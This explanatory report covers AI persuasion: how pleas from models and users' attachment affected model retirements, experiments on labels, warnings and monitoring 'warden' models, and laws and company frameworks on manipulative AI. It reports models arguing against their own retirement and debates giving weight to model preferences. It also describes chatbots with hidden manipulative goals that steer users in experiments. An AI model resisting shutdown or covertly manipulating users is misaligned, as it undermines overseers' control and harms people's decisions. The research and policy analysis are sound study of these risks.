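Anthropic says it did both in response to the model's requests, so the model seems to have influenced it. But the company had asked for the model's preferences, and neither request cost much to grant. Both also suited the company, which already planned to interview more models and had good reason to help customers move to newer ones. The case shows that a developer will grant convenient requests, but provides little evidence about expensive or unwelcome ones.

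### Why Claude 3 Opus stayed available

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying subscribers of its chatbot and to programmers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives several reasons. The model was the company's most aligned when it came out, meaning its behaviour best matched what Anthropic intended. It was also interesting to study, and many people inside and outside the company loved its sensitive, playful and philosophical style.

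In its retirement interview, the model described itself as "at peace with my own retirement" and did not plead to stay, though it said it hoped its "spark" would survive in future models. It also raised concerns about whether preservation could be fair and work for many models. Anthropic now describes preservation of that kind as its longer-term goal.

Staff attachment may therefore have mattered more than anything the model requested. A model that people enjoy talking to can gain supporters among those who decide its future without mentioning its retirement. This influence differs from the persuasion that experiments measure because it builds up through ordinary use, without anyone arguing for anything. An innocent explanation for the attachment is that staff liked Claude 3 Opus because it was a good model.

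The model's answers had a clearer effect on Anthropic's decision to give it a blog. When Anthropic asked about its preferences, the model expressed interest in sharing "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. The company planned to publish weekly essays for at least three months. It would review each essay first and could veto it, but would not edit it.

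The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* asks where caution about the model's welfare ends and marketing begins. The two motives are hard to separate, because keeping the model available to paying subscribers pleases users and also gives people a reason to subscribe. Anthropic has not promised to keep other models available, citing the cost of maintaining each one. If welfare were the main reason, one might expect Anthropic to start with the models that expressed the strongest aversion to retirement.

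### Users who campaigned for GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back after a user backlash. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a 'new home'* (2026) quotes a user whose AI companion, Rowan, disappeared while the user was typing to it and later returned "behind a paywall". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, according to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026). Programmers are scheduled to lose access to the remaining versions on 14 January 2027, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026).

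Users' attachment and OpenAI's commercial interests explain this sequence better than lobbying by the model. People who depended on GPT-4o could threaten to leave, and some did move their companions to Claude. OpenAI could satisfy the people who cared most, and earn money from them, by restoring the model only for paying customers. OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that losing the model would frustrate some users, but retired it anyway.

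PC Gamer reports that people preferred GPT-4o for relationships because it used more emotional language than its successors. That style helped create the attachment that later led users to pressure OpenAI. But OpenAI had trained the model, and users had their own reasons to value the conversations, so their protest doesn't show that GPT-4o persuaded them to support it.

Some of the model's words did become part of the campaign. One user publicly complained that the retirement came just before Valentine's Day, and shared a reply in which their AI partner agreed with the complaint and called the timing a "case study in how not to read the room". *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a speculative essay written with AI assistance, claims that users also passed on the model's words in death threats to OpenAI employees. Such a serious claim needs better evidence, and even if true,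 it wouldn't show that the words affected OpenAI's decision.

People with fewer allies have had less success. An outsider emailed Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work, shortly before the company retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025. The email, later published as *A letter to Kyle Fish on the Retirement of Claude 3 Sonnet*, did not prevent the retirement.

The table compares four models with different histories.

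| Model | What it expressed | What the developer did | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | Neutral about retirement, with small requests | Retired it and met the requests | The model's words, at low cost |
| Claude 3 Opus | At peace with retirement, interested in sharing its writing | Kept it for subscribers and published its essays | Attachment for the access, the model's words for the essays |
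| Claude Opus 4 | Pleas for its existence in fictional tests | Scheduled its retirement and promised to keep all released models' weights | Capacity for new models, and safety concerns for the promise |
| GPT-4o | Emotional conversations with users | Restored it for six months, then retired it | Users' attachment and commercial interest |

In these four cases, the models that pleaded more strongly were not treated better. Claude Opus 4 argued for its existence and still got a retirement date. Claude 3 Opus stayed in service even though it had accepted retirement. Four cases can't establish a rule, especially since popularity, cost and timing also differed, but they are evidence against the idea that developers are already giving in to whichever model argues most forcefully.

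The pace of retirements also suggests that models' pleas have limited effect. AI Central cites an estimate that the typical life of a model has fallen from 18–24 months to 6–12 months, and Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after releasing it. Retirements might have come even faster without the pleas, but competition and the need for computing power clearly have a much stronger influence on the schedule.

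### The case for acting on models' preferences

Some people think that developers should give models' preferences more weight. Tessera and Janus (2025), in *On Deprecations*, the founders of Anima Labs, make a case that doesn't depend on proving that models are conscious. Its main steps are:

1. Nobody knows whether models have moral status, or whether developers can keep much more capable models under control by force alone.
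2. Retirement does damage that saving the weights can't fully undo, because it ends the model's relationships and its place in people's work.
3. Avoiding retirement costs little.
4. Developers should therefore keep models available while the uncertainty lasts.

They also argue that each generation of models learns partly from text by and about earlier generations, so later models may learn to treat developers as adversaries if developers override models' preferences whenever it is convenient. Later models would have more reason to cooperate if developers acted as reliable partners. This would matter even if models have no experiences, because it concerns how they behave.

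The premise about cost is the easiest to dispute. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the company retires models to free capacity for new releases, and Anthropic says that costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it keeps in service. Tessera and Janus reply that computing capacity can follow demand, that cloud companies could host old models, and that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still in high demand when Anthropic withdrew it. High demand shows that a model was bringing in revenue, but not that it was the most profitable use of the same chips, which matters to a company short of capacity.

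Another proposal is to train models to accept retirement, which would remove any conflict. Tessera and Janus doubt that this can work reliably, because training might suppress what a model expresses without changing the underlying drive. It would also be harder to test whether a model wished to continue if it had been trained not to say so. The calmer answers from newer Claude models are consistent with either suppression or successful training, so they don't settle the disagreement.

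The objection most relevant to persuasion is that concern for models could give them too much influence. Tessera and Janus consider a version in which models have no experiences, and teaching people to care about them helps the models advocate for their own interests. Tessera and Janus reply that models might have moral status, and that cooperation could be the safer strategy even if models don't.

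They also argue that the risks are unequal. If cooperation fails but control succeeds, the result is bad for the models, but people can still correct it. If control fails and nobody has tried to cooperate, people will face hostile AI with no relationship to rely on. This comparison omits the possibility that acting on models' preferences might weaken control by teaching staff to defer to the models. The likelihood of that depends largely on the third premise, whether models can persuade the people who know them best.

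Mowshowitz takes a more moderate position in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praising the promise to keep weights as an excellent first step and calling for practical ways to preserve some access to older models. Preserving access for everyone who wants it would cost more than storing weights, but less than keeping every model fully in service.

Tessera and Janus acknowledge that restoring a model under pressure shows only that pressure works. A developer that decided case by case, keeping the models with the most moving pleas or the most devoted users, would reward models for their ability to influence people, whether or not those models had interests to protect. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every released model avoids this problem because pleading doesn't affect whether a model's weights are kept.

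## Tests of ways to protect people from AI persuasion

A developer can protect its own decisions from persuasion by committing to them in advance, but people who talk to chatbots need other kinds of protection. Telling them they are talking to an AI makes little or no difference, but warning them it may be trying to persuade them has roughly halved its persuasive effect in political conversations. Advice from a second model also helps, although it can lead people to reject honest advice.

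### Labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a written message is less persuasive when people know that an AI wrote it. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The text for each policy was always the same, but the researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author.

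The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), and messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive than those with the human label. Neither difference was significant. Nearly 95% of people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief can't explain the result.

The researchers had chosen policies that few people hold firm views on, corrected factual errors in the messages and called the model an expert. A plainer label on a less carefully checked message might have more effect. Older readers, however, were persuaded less by messages labelled as AI-written than by those labelled as human-written. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, though people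 may still be moved by an argument they judge unpersuasive.

The finding carries over to conversation. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which used facts to argue for the policy and had instructions to hide its aim. Some people saw a card and a permanent banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. Others saw the same label and the chatbot's aim and instructions.

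| What people saw | Rise in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of the AI label greater than 3.7 points in either direction. The label may have had little or no effect because at least 98% of each group knew that they had talked to an AI. But in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, only 31% of people who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message, and the label still made no difference. People may not care much who wrote an argument if it seems sound.

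### Warnings about persuasion

A card revealing the chatbot's aim, its method and its instruction to hide the aim reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 6.8 points (interval 4.4 to 9.3) compared with the AI label alone. Because the card revealed all three at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

A campaign that wants to deceive people is unlikely to show them such a card. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that doesn't require the persuader's cooperation. It told people that language models can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

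Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). In the second experiment, some people were also told which side the model would argue for. This more specific warning reduced the change by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone, a difference that was not significant. A chat service or a school could therefore give a useful warning without knowing which side a particular chatbot will argue for.

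The percentages are uncertain because neither study had an active control to measure how far views would have drifted anyway. If 2 of the 12.6 points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled group were drift, revealing the aim would have cut the real effect from 10.6 points to 4.3, or by 59% instead of 50%. The drift may be larger in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, where the model usually argued against people's initial views, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again. Drift doesn't affect the difference in points between people who saw a warning and people who did not.

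A warning may do less when the facts are mostly on one side. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some believers in conspiracy theories that GPT-4 would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points among people who weren't told. The interval for the difference runs from a reduction 6.1 points smaller with the warning to one 2.5 points larger, so it barely includes the possibility that the warning halved the effect. It would be close to ideal if warnings protected people from one-sided political arguments without protecting false beliefs from evidence. But the political and conspiracy experiments used different warnings, models and topics, and no experiment has compared the same warning in both settings.

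The warnings had some drawbacks. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in general trust in AI, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who learned the chatbot's aim considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An honest health campaign might face the same reaction. Neither study tested whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones or just harder to persuade. The warnings may also become less effective as people get used to them.

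### A second model that gives advice

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second model that follows a conversation and privately advises the person an AI is trying to persuade. After each message from that AI, the warden either stays silent or sends the person a short note explaining the concern and suggesting what to do. It cannot block messages or decide for the person.

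Each of the 120 participants made four simulated decisions with help from an AI. They chose between two job candidates, decided how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant, picked a business strategy for a board meeting, and invested in one of three funds. The AI gave honest help with two of these decisions but had a hidden goal in the other two, such as steering the person to a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

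Adding a warden model cut the rate at which the AI achieved its hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the Gemini 3 Flash it was monitoring. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but by only 19 points for hiring, where the reduction was not statistically significant. These rates don't measure the effect of persuasion, because some people might have made the same bad choice without any pressure.

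The warden also made people less likely to take good advice. When the AI was honest, the share of people who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden. In the hiring task, the warden often wrongly flagged a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. Some of the loss may be harmless, since people who refused the coding assistant's justified request for a folder often offered it the specific files instead.

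Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. The warden prevented about 35 bad decisions per 100 conversations with a manipulative AI, but led to about 9 fewer good decisions per 100 conversations with an honest one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a warden helps only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. If a manipulated decision is ten times as harmful as a lost good one, the threshold falls to about one in 40. A warden might therefore make sense for choosing investments or granting access to files, but less sense for everyday questions.

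The researchers also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which language models stood in for people. A weak warden reduced the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a strong one reduced it to 10.8%. This suggests that a warden need not be as capable as the model it watches. In another simulation, the manipulative AI succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its concern than when it sent only a fixed warning. But the simulated targets generally followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so these results are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much a warden would help people.

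Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. A politically or commercially biased warden could itself persuade people who trust it, so it matters who supplies and checks the warden.

### Live alerts and training

In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) compared training people before a conversation and alerting them during it. They asked 150 people to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used five manipulative tactics, including flattery, favouring a brand and claiming human experiences. Some people first read a briefing on the tactics, and some of these also wrote an example. Others had no briefing, but when a separate model detected a tactic, a cartoon dog barked and asked them to reconsider.

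| Protection | Share of the chatbot's steered suggestions that people followed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the alerts that people could dismiss had a statistically significant effect. Of the people who received them, 13% chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 50% of people who had no protection. But each group had only 30 people, and the differences between the four kinds of protection were not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that alerts work better than training.

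None of the measures significantly improved people's ability to spot the tactics. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The alerts may have made people more cautious in general, but the researchers couldn't measure the downsides of that caution because they had no honest chatbot for comparison. About a third of the dismissible alerts appeared when the script did not call for manipulation.

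There is more evidence that training protects people against misinformation in posts and articles. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments in which teaching people about misleading techniques improved their judgement without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which training helped people recognise emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true from false only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Recognising a tactic may help even less in a conversation where the model relies mainly on facts, as it did in the experiments with debaters.

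### Fact-checking during a conversation

There is less direct evidence on live fact-checking. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an experiment in which continuous automatic checking helped people judge what was true without noticeably increasing their mental effort. But when the checker was wrong, it could lead people away from accurate information.

Even a checker's rare errors would add up, because the models that faced the debaters made about 37 claims per conversation. If 30 of those were true and the checker wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms per conversation. It would also miss true facts that were selected to mislead.

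*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people believe misinformation less but did not give them lasting skill at judging claims on their own, so they might need to keep using an AI checker indefinitely.

### Limits on length and speed

Developers or regulators could make models write shorter messages or reply more slowly. Researchers have tested such limits to find out why models are persuasive, but not as a safeguard. Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human message length and typing speed, which cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. Even strict limits would therefore not make a model a weak persuader.

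Milder limits might achieve very little. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 claims instead of 26. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 with longer replies. The difference was not significant, and the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of persuasiveness. But a model that has to be brief may keep its best arguments. Limiting the number of replies might not help much either. In a second experiment, a single tailored message from GPT-5.2 had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

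The strict limits would make a chatbot much less useful. Replies of about 55 words are too short for most explanations of a medical condition or a contract, and at 92 seconds each, ten replies would take about 15 minutes. A developer could apply the limits only to political conversations, but would have to identify those conversations reliably. A speed limit would do little to restrict a campaign's reach, because a slow model can still talk to thousands of people at once. Anyone running an open model could ignore the limits.

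### Training for accuracy

Training models to be more accurate would be less of a drawback for users, because most of them want accurate answers. Costello and colleagues came closest to testing this when they instructed GPT-4o to be accurate, which made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but not at arguing against them. Whoever deploys a model can remove such an instruction, whereas training is harder to undo unless the model is open.

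The likely gain is protection from false claims rather than from persuasion in general, because imitation training in the 2025 experiments made models more accurate but no less persuasive. Telling a model to inform people instead of persuading them may not reduce its influence either. In *Just the Facts*, this instruction left GPT-4's effect on conspiracy beliefs almost unchanged, at 11.6 points. Such influence is welcome when the evidence clearly favours one side, but on a question such as the minimum wage, a model could sway people by choosing accurate facts that support one answer.

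Accuracy training could also make a model too cautious. It might refuse to help a student practise the weaker side of a debate, or avoid a claim that is probably true but hard to verify. The developer would have to decide what counts as accurate, which is difficult on disputed political questions.

Making models less persuasive by training them to avoid factual arguments would be a much worse tradeoff, because they would also lose most of their ability to correct false beliefs. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4 to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9.

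## Laws and company rules on persuasive AI

Most rules on persuasive AI forbid deception or require disclosure, and almost none limit how persuasive a model may be. A chatbot that campaigns openly and accurately for a candidate is therefore generally legal in the European Union and the United States, no matter how many votes it shifts. AI companies disagree about whether persuasion is a severe risk. OpenAI stopped treating it as one in 2025, and Google DeepMind set a threshold for it the same year.

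### The EU's ban on manipulation

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans a short list of practices outright. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, concerns manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains the conditions in the European Commission's guidelines, all of which must hold before the ban applies:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
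2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
5. A plausible causal link connects the techniques, the behaviour and the harm.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

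The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, as Chang and colleagues point out. Their small model tried to promote conspiracy theories more often after training on harmless arguments, so a company could produce such an effect by accident. The company might still escape the ban if the effect was incidental and it had taken appropriate precautions.

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which they describe as presenting arguments or information in a way that appeals to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and how it works (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025). Personalised advertising is "not inherently manipulative", provided it does not use the banned techniques or exploit vulnerabilities (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

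This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a large change in opinion doesn't show how the model caused it. An authority would therefore need to read the conversations as well as measure their effects.

The guidelines also exempt some false claims. A system that misleads people because it hallucinates, meaning it produces false information by mistake, does not breach the ban if its provider has warned users that this can happen. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue using information, 38% of its claims were inaccurate, and people rarely notice such errors. A provider could call all such inaccurate claims mistakes, even if it had chosen the instruction that produced them.

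### Disclosure and political advertising

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires those who publish deepfakes, or some AI-written text on matters of public interest, to disclose that they used AI. The Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026.

Complying with Article 50 does not make a manipulative system legal. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the article's disclosure duties apply in addition to the much narrower ban on manipulative AI. A label can still help a company's case because, according to the guidelines, labelling a deepfake reduces the risk of deceiving people.

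Article 50 is unlikely to make people harder to persuade, because AI labels made almost no difference in the experiments unless they also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions. There is still a good reason to require disclosure, since people may want to know whether they are talking to an AI even if knowing doesn't affect how easily they are persuaded.

The EU's political advertising regulation (2024/900) comes closer to requiring disclosure of the aim. Since 10 October 2025, political adverts have had to carry a label identifying them as political and naming the sponsor, along with a notice on their funding and targeting. Advertisers need explicit consent to use people's personal data to target them online, and may not profile them using sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnicity.

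If voters know which party sponsors a chatbot, they can tell roughly what that party wants. No experiment has tested a sponsor label on its own, though, and the card that halved a chatbot's effect gave people much more information. The limits on targeting may do little to reduce the conversation's persuasiveness, because personal data added very little in the largest experiments. They could have more effect by restricting which voters a campaign can select. How they apply is less clear when a voter volunteers a political opinion halfway through a chat and the model adapts its next argument.

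### An honest chatbot that changes an election

Suppose a party in an EU country runs a chatbot that makes only accurate claims and tells users that it is an AI, which party runs it and that its purpose is to win their votes. It talks with 100,000 of the rival party's supporters, and one in 25 switches, the rate in the American election experiment. The party gains 4,000 votes and its rival loses 4,000, enough to overturn a lead of almost 8,000.

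| Rule | Does it apply? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Almost certainly not | No ban |
| Article 50 of the AI Act | Yes | The AI label is enough |
| Political advertising regulation | Yes | Sponsor label, notice and limits on targeting |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 | Risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Code of Practice | Only to the developer of the underlying model | The developer must assess the risk of manipulation |

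The chatbot falls outside Article 5 because it does not use deceptive techniques and leaves voters able to make an informed choice. Harm would also be hard to prove. The guidelines cover financial, physical and psychological harm, and voting for a different candidate is none of these. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly argues that profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm. An authority might argue that the campaign's scale makes it harmful, since scale is one of the factors in the guidelines, but the same argument would apply to any effective campaign.

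The EU AI Act's high-risk rules come closest to covering a chatbot built to sway voters. Annex III lists systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, but excludes tools that only help a campaign organise itself. The EU has postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. These duties will require more work from developers, but they don't limit how many people a chatbot may persuade.

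If the chatbot kept its AI label but hid its purpose, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, it could still satisfy Article 50. It would no longer fit the guidelines' description of lawful persuasion, which includes explaining the system's objectives, but Article 5 would not ban it unless the authority could show significant harm. The political advertising regulation would be more useful, because the chatbot would be missing its sponsor label.

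Allowing a party to use an honest chatbot is defensible, because campaigns exist to persuade voters and a ban based on effectiveness would also cover a talented canvasser. The law does less to ensure that the chatbot is accurate. None of the disclosure rules requires a party's claims to be true. The high-risk rules will require an appropriate level of accuracy, but regulators will have to decide whether that applies to political arguments.

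### The EU's Code of Practice for developers

The AI Act places separate duties on companies that develop the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and the European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant to only a small number of providers. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four risks that signatories must pay particular attention to: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must develop scenarios for how each risk could arise in the real world.

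The Code covers some of what Article 5 misses. A developer has to consider manipulation before anyone is harmed, and across all uses of its model rather than in a single product. The Code also treats a model's tendency to systematically produce false beliefs as a form of deception.

Signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code's reporting duties are also a poor match for persuasion. A developer must report its model's involvement in serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment within 15. The 15-day deadline also applies to breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A covert campaign that shifted an election might fall into this last group, but only if it broke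 such a law. Someone would also have to discover the shift, which is difficult without a controlled comparison.

### The United States and China

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a purchase or a vote. A bot that clearly discloses what it is does not break this law, so a labeled campaign chatbot would comply whether or not its claims were accurate.

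American federal rules deal mainly with how a message reaches people. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls, so callers generally need consent before using one to call a mobile phone. Campaigns can send text messages without consent if they don't use an autodialler. These rules could limit a campaign's reach, which may matter more than how persuasive its chatbot is, but they don't cover the conversation after a voter replies.

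California's newer law on advanced models, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is about catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with it, refers to incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Even changing the result of an election would not normally meet that description.

China's rules on AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional connection with users took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 would have prohibited emotional manipulation and required services to remind users that they were talking to an AI, including after two hours of continuous use. The experiments hardly cover the kind of influence these rules target, because participants talked with a model for minutes instead of months. The rules might not cover a political chatbot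 that argues from facts without playing a character.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles risks of severe harm from its models. The first version, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks that OpenAI tracked and graded from low to critical. The others were cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and models acting autonomously. The 15 April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only three areas and no longer includes persuasion.

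The new version of OpenAI's risk framework covers only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as technical standards and state laws for showing where AI content comes from. The company said it would continue to restrict the use of its products for influence operations.

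Mowshowitz called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thinks OpenAI's concerns about persuasion cover only mundane, reversible harms, and he doesn't expect future harms to stay that way. A sufficiently persuasive model might also convince other AI systems. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe gave a milder reading in Fortune (2025), suggesting that OpenAI might now handle persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

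The evidence since then supports each side on different criteria. The controlled experiments show that persuasion is measurable. OpenAI has a stronger case on severity and irreversibility, because most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared after five to ten months and nobody has shown that a model changed an election. But a short-lived effect on voters can have a lasting consequence, because an election result stands even if they later change their minds.

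OpenAI brought persuasion back into its rules in May 2026, in a weaker form. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, as the EU's Code expects. It describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Without a tier, no result in a persuasion experiment would automatically require stronger safeguards or delay a release.

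OpenAI has found several influence operations through monitoring, but monitoring can't replace testing. The company can see what an operation asks ChatGPT to write, but not whether readers change their minds. An experiment before release could show whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one. A company of OpenAI's size can afford both monitoring and testing.

When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were reaching the framework's critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The reason it gave concerned cyberattacks, not persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 update when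 it declared the company's Astra model a critical cybersecurity risk. It is unclear whether the rewrite will restore persuasion to the framework.

OpenAI has also changed its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The October 2026 version says models should be honest and help users make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This goal addresses Sam Altman's worry about unintended influence more directly than a rule against misuse would. OpenAI concedes that current models do not yet fully follow the new version. The goal also needs a test that compares what users decide with and without the model's help.

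### Google DeepMind's threshold and Anthropic's election rules

In September 2025, Google DeepMind took the opposite course to OpenAI and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for extra precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people.

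The Gemini 3 Pro studies show what testing for such a level involves, since they measured both the model's use of manipulative cues and the resulting changes in belief and behaviour. It is difficult to decide how large a change must be to reach the level. A 10-point shift might be harmless on an obscure policy but disastrous if it leads people to stop taking a medicine. Whether a model causes "severe harm" also depends on how many people it reaches, which no laboratory study can measure. The threshold gives Google a reason to keep testing but leaves it considerable freedom to interpret the results.

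Anthropic concentrates on how people use its models. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) prohibits using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake content to influence political debate or spread misleading information about voting, but allows ordinary campaign material. The company reasons that models can help democracy if they answer political questions accurately and impartially, so it also trains Claude to treat opposing views in equal depth.

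Before the American midterms, Anthropic tested Claude on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as writing campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The models scored lower, at 94% and 90%, in longer simulated conversations that copied the tactics of influence operations.

Even with those scores, someone who keeps trying could succeed. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 46%. If each had a 10% chance, it would be 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once may refuse similar ones. Anthropic also monitors use after release, which is how it found the nine influence operations it described in 2026.

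Anthropic has tested whether models can plan and run an influence operation by themselves. With safeguards, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though the company says they would still need substantial human direction.

These rules fit the evidence on covert operations well. They are less relevant to honest persuasion, where Chen and colleagues found Claude models the most persuasive of those they tested. Balanced answers protect people who ask Claude a political question, but don't restrain a campaign that openly asks it to argue for one side. Critics who worry about persuasiveness itself, and not just deception, would still want something closer to Google DeepMind's threshold.

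### Who gains from persuasive models

Hackenburg and colleagues describe three groups that might benefit. Wealthy campaigns, companies and governments could afford the best models and replace the professionals they now pay to persuade people by text. Small charities and activists could get skilled advocacy that they couldn't afford before. Model suppliers could influence a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides can buy the same access.

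A rough calculation shows how these advantages compare. Suppose two opposing campaigns each get a different 2% of voters to have a conversation, and each conversation has a lasting effect of 1.9 points. Their effects then cancel out. The table shows the net shift across all voters if one thing changes.

| Change | Calculation | Net shift |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign has conversations with 10% of voters | (10% − 2%) × 1.9 | 0.15 points |
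| A supplier refuses one campaign, whose replacement model is half as persuasive | 2% × (1.9 − 0.95) | 0.02 points |
| A supplier's everyday chatbot leans towards one side, with a lasting effect of 0.25 points on 40% of voters | 40% × 0.25 | 0.10 points |
| A small group joins one side and talks to 0.2% of voters | 0.2% × 1.9 | 0.004 points |

All of these numbers except the 1.9 are invented, and different assumptions would change the order. But the example shows why equal access to a model would not make a contest equal. A rich campaign can pay to contact more voters, while a small group with the same model still has to find people to talk to. Even so, money can't make unwilling voters reply.

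A small group has a greater advantage when it needs to persuade only a few people. A local charity with 500 supporters could use a model to ask each of them for a donation, without hiring canvassers. Open models also make it harder for a supplier to exclude anyone. A small open model, with the help of a filter, was about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

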